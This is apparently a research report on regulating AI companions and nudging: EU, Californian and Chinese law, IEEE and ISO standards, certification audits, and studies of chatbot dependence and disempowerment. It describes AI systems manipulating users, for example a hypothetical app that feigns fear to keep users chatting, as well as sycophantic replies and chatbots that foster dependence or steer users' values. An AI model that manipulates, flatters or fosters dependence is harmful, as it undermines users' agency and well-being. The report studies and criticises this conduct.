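The Initiative applies the same opt-in rule to nudging. A nudge steers people's choices without forbidding any, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level. Users should be able to check the facts behind a nudge, reject it, and find out from a log who nudged them, how and why. Developers should add protections for children and for anyone who cannot give informed consent. They should collect data on how susceptible a person is to nudges only if that person opts in. This rule would be hard for a companion app to follow, because every conversation reveals which appeals work on the user.

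Any opt-in rule becomes weaker when people tire of being asked for consent. The Initiative concedes that consent alone may not protect people from exploitation, but does not say what else would be enough.

The chapter generally allows a system to deceive someone for that person's own benefit, for example in a rescue or in the care of children and older people. The designer has to justify the deception, and an outside authority should certify the reasons. Suppose a care robot tells a woman with dementia that her late husband is at work. The lie spares her from grieving again, but she has not agreed to it, and other people have decided what benefits her.

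### Standards on empathy, nudging and children

IEEE 7014, the *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), covers machines that imitate empathy, from development to decommissioning. Its purpose, according to the working group's IEEE page, is to maximise human flourishing and protect users from bias, abuse or exploitation. The standard is free to download.

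A newer document, IEEE 7014.1, *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), relates more closely to companion chatbots. It covers general-purpose AI that companies market as a companion, partner, co-pilot or assistant. This wide scope is sensible because people also confide in assistants that nobody designed as friends. The IEEE approved the document in February 2026, but only as a recommended practice.

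Two separate projects on nudging are unfinished. The older one, IEEE P7008, *Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems*, defines nudges as "overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations" that influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This is much broader than the usual idea of a nudge, which is an open suggestion, such as a canteen placing fruit in plain sight. *Wanted*, a call for contributors from the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, explains that an AI system may also choose whom to nudge, adapt its method to each person, and learn from what works.

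ISO's *Artificial intelligence — AI-enhanced nudging* lists the newer project, ISO/IEC 25029, as a draft international standard open to votes and comments from ISO's members. The draft contains guidelines and requirements for designing nudges. JTC 21 is responsible for the European version, prEN ISO/IEC 25029. The German comment period ran from 3 July to 3 September 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), links the draft to no EU directive or regulation, so a company that followed it could not expect a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

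The main document on children is IEEE 2089, published in 2021. It draws on the principles of the 5Rights Foundation, a British charity that campaigns for children's rights online. An organisation that follows it works out how its service could affect children of different ages, including children it never meant to attract, and reduces the risks throughout the service's life. The standard covers digital services in general. It gives the maker of a companion app a process for finding out whether twelve-year-olds are using the app, but sets no specific limit on how attached they may become to it.

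### The EU's test for banned manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. It applies whether or not a system counts as high-risk, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The first of its two bans on manipulation applies only when several elements are all present.

In a hypothetical example, a companion app responds to a user's "goodnight" by saying it is frightened of being alone and begging for a few more minutes. The company tested this plea on 10,000 users and sent another 10,000 a plain goodnight. Fifteen minutes later, 38% of the first group were still chatting, compared with 12% of the second.

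| Element of the ban | The companion app |
|---|---|
| Somebody sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Present, if the app is available in the EU |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably present. Users can see the plea, so it is not subliminal, but the fear is invented and the company keeps the plea because it works |
| The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially | Probably present, given the gap between 38% and 12% |
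| The technique appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision | Arguable. Users know that they are talking to software, but guilt can still cloud their judgement |
| It causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Probably present for about 26 users in every 100 |
| The result is significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to be | Doubtful for most users |

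The last element is the hardest to prove. Fifteen minutes of lost sleep is not significant harm, but a few users may stay until three in the morning for months, or stop seeing friends. A regulator would have to look at these heaviest users, because an average over all 10,000 would make the plea's effect look trivial. Under the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended any harm.

The second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. It would help a 13-year-old user more than a lonely adult. The preamble's examples of a vulnerable situation are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority, so it's uncertain whether ordinary loneliness qualifies.

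### Companion laws in the United States and China

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots mainly through disclosure and crisis planning. Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by an operator's violation can sue. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires reminders and a procedure for suicidal users.

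The pleading app could comply with both laws. An earlier version of California's bill would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that keeps people playing slot machines, but legislators removed that clause.

China's rules go much further. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. A Japanese law firm has translated the full text as シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Its main provisions on dependence and manipulation are:

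- Providers may not flatter users so excessively that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions (Article 8).
- Providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction (Article 10).
- Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companions (Article 14).
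- Users get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and a prominent notice that they are talking to AI if they show signs of dependence (Article 18).
- When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to prevent it (Article 19).

Article 19 would forbid the plea even without proof of harm. Article 10 is unusual because it concerns a company's aims. A company that rewards its model for longer conversations, and knows that dependent users talk longest, would struggle to show that it does not aim to make users dependent. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (roughly 25,000 euros) even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health, so the authorities' power to shut down a service is a stronger deterrent.

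None of these laws cites a technical standard. California requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts without naming any. Article 6 of the Chinese rules promotes the development of standards, but those standards did not exist when the rules took effect. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), the deputy head of a Chinese standards institute lists supporting standards among the next steps. Without such standards, each provider has to decide what counts as excessive flattery or a sign of dependence.

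### Does chatbot use make people lonely?

Chinese officials had reasons for concern. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not real people. But a survey can't show whether AI made them feel that way.

A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab comes closer to testing this. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

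The assigned conditions had no significant effects. Participants who used the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or people who were becoming lonelier may have used it more.

An earlier version of the paper reported small benefits from the voice chatbots after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment is risky because the voice affected how long people used the chatbots. People with the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. People with equal usage may therefore differ in other ways across the groups, so comparing them loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

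The trial also can't show how using a chatbot compares with not using one, because every participant used one. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, far below the two hours that trigger China's reminder. Most participants (71.5%) had never used a companion chatbot.

### How well do assistants support agency?

Researchers can also test the chatbots themselves. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, sent 25 language models 3,000 simulated messages from users, 500 for each of six behaviours. Another model marked every reply out of ten by deducting points for specific faults. The averages, as percentages, were:

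| Behaviour | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Ask for crucial missing information instead of guessing | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Accept a user's unusual priorities | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Point out a false statement in the user's message | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
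| Encourage learning | Guide the user without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Decline to become a partner, friend or adviser | 33.0% |

In the test on important decisions, the simulated users asked the assistant to decide for them and gave reasons, such as stress. Most assistants hesitated, then recommended a course of action anyway.

No developer did well on everything. Anthropic's models had the best overall record but the worst average on value manipulation, 25.1%. In those tests, an assistant lost points for steering a user back towards money when the user cared more about, for example, palindromes. Newer models were not always better. Several Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

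Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores are better evidence of how much design choices matter than of how current products behave. Each test was also a single message, whereas attachment builds up over many conversations. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers against trying to maximise the score.

They also had 468 people mark 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, individual people's marks agreed with the average of the others' at only 0.32, while the AI marker's agreed with the human average at 0.58. The AI marker therefore predicted the average opinion reasonably well, but the low figure for people suggests that they don't share a clear idea of what supports agency.

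### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's Claude. They used a tool that summarizes conversations without showing researchers the raw text. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic.

They looked for three ways a conversation could disempower someone. It could distort the person's beliefs about reality, lead them to judgements that don't reflect their values, or lead them to act against those values. For example, if someone wants to protect a forest, a chatbot might convince them that the forest is scrubland, talk them out of caring about it, or draft a letter to the council that misstates their view.

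Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. The risks were highest in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying. A few later regretted sending such messages, and the summaries included the phrase "it wasn't me".

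These figures mostly measure risk, because the researchers could rarely see what users did afterwards. The estimates also depend on how an AI system classified the conversations. Moderate and severe risks became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people sending feedback may have changed.

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment. Ratings of this kind were involved in ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic had trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies. Even this model sometimes gave the more disempowering reply a higher score.

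### When should protection override choice?

Many protections don't restrict users' choices. For example, users can keep talking after a break reminder, or after an AI companion accepts their "goodnight". These measures support both well-being and agency, and the main objection to them is that reminders can be annoying.

The conflict begins when a well-informed person under no pressure wants something that may be bad for them. One example would be a 70-year-old widower who talks to a companion app for three hours every evening. It never pleads with him to stay, but he has stopped going to his choir and says he prefers the app.

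Sturgeon and colleagues would give the app a lower score for agreeing to be his companion, because such relationships can lead to over-reliance. They acknowledge the objections that the relationship may not reduce his agency and that agreeing might be appropriate for a product built for companionship. Sharma and colleagues put more weight on his own values. They do not regard deferring to an AI system as harmful in itself, but they warn that a system that replaces a user's values with its own can disempower him, even if the aim is good. By that standard, an app that kept lecturing him about the choir might threaten his agency more than one that agreed to be his companion.

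Governments disagree too. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a Fudan University comparison based on the draft Chinese rules, finds that American laws let users decide what relationship they want with a chatbot and leave them to bear the consequences, except in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach starts from users' vulnerability and treats the relationship as a matter for society. This contrast fits the treatment of adults but is slightly overstated, since California also has special rules for minors.

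The Chinese approach has already taken some choices away from users. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that shortly before the rules took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew the companions that people had created on their services. The rules do not ban companions for adults, so the companies may have found it easier to remove the feature than to make it comply. Adults who had used it without trouble lost the feature along with those who had become dependent on it.

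The grounds for overriding a user's choice are stronger when the user is a child, when a life is in immediate danger, or when manipulation produced the choice. The Chinese rules rely heavily on age. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises them for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups and proposes adding mental state. This would help an adult with delusions, but the provider would have to infer users' mental health from their private conversations, which conflicts with users' control over their own data.

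Article 13 of the Chinese rules raises a similar problem. It requires a provider to contact a user's guardian or emergency contact if the user is clearly about to attempt suicide or faces a major financial loss. The duty is easy to defend in cases of suicide but more doubtful in cases of financial loss, because adults are normally free to make bad investments, and a user may be hiding savings from the emergency contact. People may also confide less in an app that might call their relatives.

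Sometimes a person's own choices conflict. A user of the pleading app might set herself a 30-minute limit at lunchtime, then ask the app to lift it at midnight. Sharma and colleagues define values as lasting principles rather than passing preferences, which favours the lunchtime decision. But only she can say which decision reflects her values, and she may not know until the next morning. The app could let her choose at lunchtime how hard the limit will be to lift, for instance by adding a ten-minute wait. That would protect her without anyone else deciding what is good for her, but a company that profits from longer conversations has little reason to offer it.

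## What does a certificate show about agency and well-being?

A certificate can show that a company has planned for human oversight, but not that its products leave people better off. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors examine how a company manages AI rather than how its products affect people. The IEEE's scheme, CertifAIEd, assesses individual products and covers human oversight in more depth, but it doesn't measure well-being either. A company could therefore be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, and its product under CertifAIEd, even if the product leaves its users worse off.

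### Who checks the auditor

A company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body, whose auditors compare the company's documents and practices with the standard. An accreditation body checks that the certification body is competent and consistent. For example, the British and Dutch accreditation bodies check the certification body BSI, and the American one accredited it for ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) exists so that countries recognise each other's accreditation. IAF (2023) counted 75 accreditation bodies in its recognition arrangement and more than 2,000 certification bodies, which had issued about 2 million management-system certificates.

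According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate typically lasts three years, with a smaller "surveillance" audit each year. In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to the general standard for certification bodies. The first certificates came earlier, and Amazon's cloud business had an accredited one by November 2024.

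The company chooses and pays the certification body that audits it, which gives that body a reason to be lenient, especially in a market that BSI describes as "becoming crowded". Accreditation limits this, because a body can lose it for being lenient, but only if someone discovers the leniency.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires on behalf of people

The public sample of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), includes the first part of the requirements and the full table of contents. Under the standard, the company decides which of its activities the management system covers and sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. Its top managers set an AI policy and assign responsibilities.

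An annex adds 38 controls (measures that change a risk) under nine objectives. They cover policy, roles, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, transparency and third parties, according to *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models. The company lists the controls it needs in a "statement of applicability" and justifies leaving out the others.

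The impact assessment is the requirement that most directly concerns people. ISO/IEC define it as a formal, documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* explains that a company needs one when a system could have a large effect.

The standard is vaguer about responsible use. Its introduction warns that systems which keep learning can change their behaviour, so companies need to take special care to use them responsibly as they change.

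The contents list has no separate clause on human oversight, though it has clauses on competence and awareness. The annex of controls, which is not in the free sample, may cover oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that auditors under ISO/IEC 42001 check whether management processes exist, not whether the staff involved understand the AI. If so, a bank could pass with a trained and properly appointed loan officer who can't tell when the system is wrong.

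### What the auditor asks to see

Suppose a company sells schools an app that tutors 11-year-olds in fractions. Its auditor would ask for documents such as these:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the management system | Whether the tutoring app is covered | How the company treats anything outside the scope |
| AI policy and objectives | What managers want to achieve | Whether pupils benefit if they achieve it |
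| Risk criteria and records of action | Which risks the company accepts, and what it did about the rest | Whether pupils and parents would accept the same risks |
| Impact assessment | Which effects on pupils the company considered | Whether its predictions came true |
| Statement of applicability | Which controls it chose, and why it left out others | Whether the chosen controls work |
| Internal audits and management reviews | Whether the company checks its own procedures | Whether pupils learn fractions |

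The auditor then decides whether the company conforms and records any unmet requirements, called "nonconformities". *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which proposes a way to add technical security findings to such audits, notes that the result does not certify the safety of the system in use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that a certificate doesn't attest that any particular system is lawful or fair, and that the standard for certification bodies makes the same point. A note to the definition of a control in ISO/IEC 42001 says that controls may not always have the intended effect.

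The certificate still has some value. If the app starts giving wrong answers, a company with an effective management system should have someone responsible for finding out why, and the auditor can check the next year whether that person did. But a school that wants to know whether the app teaches well needs different evidence.

### Impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42005, published in May 2025, explains how to assess the impact of a single AI system. It is guidance, so a company cannot be certified to it, but one of its annexes shows how to use it with ISO/IEC 42001.

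*ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, by the law firm CMS, describes the assessment method. A company first describes its AI system, the system's data, and its intended and unintended uses. It then consults the people affected directly or indirectly, including vulnerable groups, and judges how large and how likely each benefit and harm is. It sets thresholds for which sensitive uses need higher-level approval. It should repeat the assessment when the system, its users or the law changes significantly.

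For the tutoring app, this means asking teachers and pupils as well as engineers, and asking again after a major update. The guidance also includes a template and a classification of harms and benefits. In CMS's summary, the classification covers objectives such as fairness, privacy, reliability and environmental impact. The examples don't include well-being or agency, so a company that considers only those examples might never ask whether pupils have become bored, anxious or dependent on hints.

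### A European standard without the legal effect

CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026 without changing the text. National standards bodies had until September to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. But the European edition is not a harmonised standard, so unlike EN 18286 it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

Its public sample mentions no request from the Commission, and its contents list has no Z annex. A company with a certificate may have done much of the work the Act requires, but it has to demonstrate compliance separately.

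*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), which examines emotion recognition from faces, makes the same point and contrasts ISO/IEC 42001 with a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The catalogue has detailed criteria for a system's technical characteristics and behaviour, and a provider that assesses its own product will also need such criteria.

### What CertifAIEd looks for

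The IEEE began work on its ethics certification programme in 2018 and promoted it in the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The first phase produced criteria for transparency, accountability and algorithmic bias, according to I-Connect007, an electronics trade publication. A fourth set, on privacy, came later. The programme is now called CertifAIEd. Its criteria are not an IEEE standard, because they did not go through the balloting that a standard requires.

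The accountability criteria, published as a specification by IEEE (2022), are the most relevant to human agency. They include five "drivers" that support accountability, among them human oversight and the way users interact with the system, and three "inhibitors" that undermine it: errors, poor records and rubber stamping. For human oversight, a company has to provide:

- tools that explain the system, built in from the design phase
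- human review in proportion to the risk
- a protocol for human intervention
- a protocol for "black box" situations
- management's approval of the intended use and its risks
- a chart of who is responsible at each stage.

It also has to guard against harmful human intervention. This requirement is unusual and sensible, because reviewers can add more errors than they remove. Users should know that they are dealing with AI, and be able to opt out (for example by speaking to a person) and challenge a decision. CertifAIEd is therefore one of the few schemes here that give powers to users as well as overseers.

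Assessors normally score each requirement from 1 to 5, and 3 is the usual pass mark. The score is an "aggregate" of more detailed goals. If assessors took a simple average, strong paperwork could hide a serious gap. Suppose the tutoring company scores as follows on the six items above:

(4 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 5) ÷ 6 = 3

It would pass with almost no plan for how a teacher could intervene. To guard against this, the specification also has assessors report any critical findings and lets them demand more than a 3 where the risk is high. The outcome then depends on whether they regard the missing plan as critical.

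How many requirements a system must meet depends on its risk. A product likely to harm people's well-being, health, safety or privacy has to meet all the accountability requirements. The definition of ethical accountability also mentions well-being. But none of the four sets of criteria is about well-being, and the accountability criteria don't require a company to measure it before or after people use the product, although IEEE 7010 does.

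### An email sorter in Vienna

The best-documented certification, also one of the first, is for a system built by Wiener Stadtwerke, a group of public utilities owned by the City of Vienna. The system sorts customers' emails into about 15 categories. The group's energy company receives more than 1,000 emails a day, and sorting them took one employee's whole working day, at just under 30 seconds each.

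Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at Wiener Stadtwerke, describes the assessment in an article for IEEE. After hearing how the system worked, five IEEE experts rated how likely it was to undermine each of 26 values, such as dignity and trust. They judged the overall risk to be low, chose accountability as the most relevant set of criteria, and selected 43 criteria from it. Wiener Stadtwerke responded with a 150-page "Case for Ethics" that included technical documents, screenshots and meeting minutes. The experts commented on every criterion, suggested improvements and recommended certification.

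Schabus considers the framework thorough and practical, but he works for the company that earned the certificate. The email sorter was also an easy case. Staff still read each message and decided what to do, so a sorting error would mostly cause delay. The article doesn't list the 26 values or the 43 criteria, and a reader who was considering the framework asked in the comments to see them.

IEEE (2021) announced that Vienna was the first city in the world to earn the mark, which makes the achievement sound larger than the certification of one email sorter. IEEE's current overview of the programme, *The Global Mark of Ethical and Trustworthy AI*, quotes a Vienna official who gives the importance of data protection as the reason for seeking certification. If he means the email sorter, the quotation is misleading, because the experts assessed the sorter for accountability and did not use the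 privacy criteria.

### A certificate, or just an assessment

IEEE now sells professional certification for individuals, certification for products and a licensed curriculum for teaching, and has a separate programme on responsible AI for children. Product certification has four phases: agreeing on the scope, determining the ethical risks, assessing the product against the relevant criteria, and issuing the mark. IEEE's European site describes the subject of the assessment as "ethics governance" during design and implementation, so even the product certificate is partly about the organisation.

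In 2026 IEEE also offered a cheaper option, under which a trained individual can review a product and license the logo "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". New assessors pay $999 a year, and the company pays $499 a year for each product in a public registry. Upgrading to full certification costs another $2,999, minus the listing fee. IEEE calls the cheaper option a "basic review" and says it does not meet the requirements for certification. Small companies may find it useful, but a parent who sees the logo on a tutoring app could easily mistake it for the full certification mark.

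### A tutoring app that passes twice

In the autumn term, pupils spend an average of 20 hours on the fractions app and gain 8 points on a test written by their school. Over Christmas, the company adds daily streaks and quicker hints. In the spring term, similar pupils spend 30 hours on the app and gain 6 points. Use has risen by 50%, while learning per hour has halved:

8 ÷ 20 = 0.4 points an hour

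6 ÷ 30 = 0.2 points an hour

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the auditor's assessment depends largely on the objective the company chose. If the objective was to increase use by 20%, the update is a success, and the auditor can confirm that the company set a goal, monitored it and reviewed the result. If the objective was to improve test scores, the auditor could ask for the results and for evidence of how managers responded to the fall in scores. The company might still keep its certificate if it recorded the problem and planned a correction.

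The CertifAIEd assessors would look more closely at the app, asking how a pupil can reach a human teacher, who can switch off the hints, and what tests the company has run. They might also notice that a pupil can hardly opt out of an app that the school assigns as homework. But the accountability criteria let the company decide what counts as good performance. If the company's records show that the app's answers are correct 99% of the time, the app could pass even if pupils copy those answers without understanding them.

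| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | CertifAIEd accountability criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company consider possible harm to pupils? | Yes, in its impact assessment | Yes, in the risk profile and the required evidence |
| Can a pupil opt out or challenge the app? | Only if the company's controls cover it | Yes, the company has to show how |
| Did pupils learn less after the update? | Only if learning is one of the company's own objectives | Only if the company includes learning in its performance records |
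| Did the extra ten hours displace sleep or friends? | Only if the company chose to ask | Only if the company chose to ask |

A good impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005 would give the company another chance to find the problem, because streaks and hints are arguably a significant change. The assessment would still need a comparison group, since fractions might simply be harder in spring.

### Who holds certificates

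No reliable count exists of certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard. Global STD's *Infografia ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives figures for 16 older standards, including 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, on quality management, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. People can check individual certificates in IAF CertSearch, the International Accreditation Forum's public database, but a count from it could be too low. The forum made the database mandatory for certification bodies in October 2024, but Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, states in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it does not enforce the rule and that publishing the data there may be unlawful.

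AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024. It covers four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Q Business, an assistant; a tool that extracts text from documents; and a tool that transcribes speech. The first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. Suprema, which makes access control systems for buildings, obtained a certificate in 2026, according to SDM's *Suprema Obtains ISO/IEC 42001 Certification for AI Management Systems* (2026).

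AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* also names Anthropic, IBM's Granite models and the automation company UiPath. It is a weaker source because it describes Anthropic's January 2025 certificate as the first, although Amazon had announced its own two months earlier.

A certificate's scope matters as much as its name. Amazon's announcement covers four services, so a customer who uses a fifth can't assume that the auditors looked at it.

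### Do certificates reward paperwork?

Critics of certification argue that companies learn to produce the right documents instead of better products. The CertifAIEd criteria address this by treating rubber stamping as an inhibitor and requiring a company to show that its ethics policy is more than nominal. But most of the evidence the specification requires is further documents, such as organisation charts, annual reports and minutes of board meetings. The required questionnaires from business partners and other interested parties are harder to fake. For the company's wider ethical profile, the criteria also include interviews with employees and, where relevant, clients.

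Paperwork can still protect people. If the tutoring company has to record who approved the new hints and why, a school that complains can find out whether anyone considered the effect on learning, even if nobody at the company remembers the decision.

ISO 9001 and the other older management-system standards have the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 42001, so experience with them is relevant. Companies have paid for well over a million of these certificates, which shows that certificates have commercial value but not that certified companies do better work. IAF (2024) reports that the team behind its database detects an estimated 20,000 fake certificates a year. Forging a certificate is worthwhile only if many buyers never check, so the fakes support the critics' view of how buyers use certificates, but they are little evidence about companies that earn theirs honestly.

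To find out whether adopting a standard makes a difference, researchers need to follow similar companies before and after some of them adopt it. Comparing certified and uncertified companies would not be enough, because well-run companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. Researchers also need to measure something outside the audit, such as injuries, complaints or, for the tutoring app, test scores.

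There is not yet much evidence of this kind for AI. *LAAF* describes the evidence on adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 as thin, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. Research on auditing is also at an early stage. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, found that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals and that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard or certification. Amazon's audit without findings could reflect either a well-run company or a lenient auditor.

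A school choosing a tutoring app can learn more by asking for the documents behind a certificate. The scope shows whether the certificate covers the app, the statement of applicability shows which controls the company left out, and the impact assessment shows whether anyone consulted pupils. The school should also ask for test results from pupils who used the current version, which neither certificate requires the company to have.

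## Have companies changed what their systems optimise?

Some companies have changed what their systems optimise, but there is little evidence that ethics guidelines or technical standards were the cause. A company can endorse a guideline without changing its products, or change them because of falling use, bad publicity or a new law and then describe the change in the guideline's language. To show that guidance caused a change, researchers would have to compare people who had it with similar people who did not, or find internal records that give it as a reason.

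### A code of ethics that changed no decisions

The best-known comparison concerns individual developers. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas, most of them from posts in a programmers' forum. In one, a developer could either copy data to a personal drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office.

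All participants imagined starting work as a company's lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars kept emissions within legal limits only when it detected an inspection. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals with the code of ethics were willing to write software that evades tests, compared with 21 of the 56 without it.

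The experiment measured what people said they would do, and it was too small to rule out a modest effect. The control group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment shows only that a written code added nothing detectable to a general statement of values. A news story may have had more influence than the code. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case said they would write the software, and the other students were significantly more willing to write it. However, students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

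Results from other fields are mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several more studies for the view that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions. No one seems to have since run a controlled replication with software developers.

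Developers also face pressures that a code of ethics does not remove. In a survey reported in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of 22 developers who put deadlines first said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of 25 who put investors' expectations first. The groups are small, but the results suggest looking at the people who set a company's goals as well as those who write its software.

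### Facebook's points for "meaningful" interaction

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new goal for the News Feed, which would focus less on helping people find relevant content and more on helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research that found passive media consumption, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people. He expected the change to reduce the time users spent on Facebook.

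*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reports a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook. Neither motive involved an ethics standard, and IEEE 7010 did not yet exist.

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions". A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on how the people knew each other. Here are two invented posts, before any multipliers:

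| Post | Likes | Reactions | Significant comments | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 120 | 10 hearts | 2 | 120 + 50 + 60 = 230 |
| Insult to cyclists | 20 | 30 angry faces | 25 | 20 + 150 + 750 = 920 |

The insult scores four times as much as the photo, even though the photo pleased more people, because an angry comment earns as many points as a kind one.

The change helped the business. People spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Facebook's researchers noted in November 2019 that the measure had quickly helped with the engagement problem, according to KEYT, a Californian broadcaster.

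When Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt that the quality of their feeds had decreased. Company researchers also found that publishers and political parties were shifting their posts toward outrage. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from 50% to 80% because of the change. Misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

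In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the part of its formula for civic and health posts that boosted those people were likely to comment on or share further down a chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that this reduction helped limit false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other topics. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI stands for "meaningful social interactions", a measure that Facebook had introduced in the name of well-being.

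By September 2020 an emoji reaction earned between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of leaked documents. Even if reactions earned no points, the insult would still outrank the holiday photo, by 770 points to 180. In August 2021, after user surveys and public criticism, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

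The leaked memos are strong evidence of what staff believed and what managers decided, but they don't include a controlled measurement of users' well-being. Some of the outside critics also had commercial motives. BuzzFeed, whose chief executive had complained about the change, lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018. Facebook responded that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. A spokesperson quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* added that meaningful engagement with friends and family is better for well-being than the alternative. That may well be true, but a high comment count could reflect either such engagement or a quarrel.

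### What people react to and what they say they want

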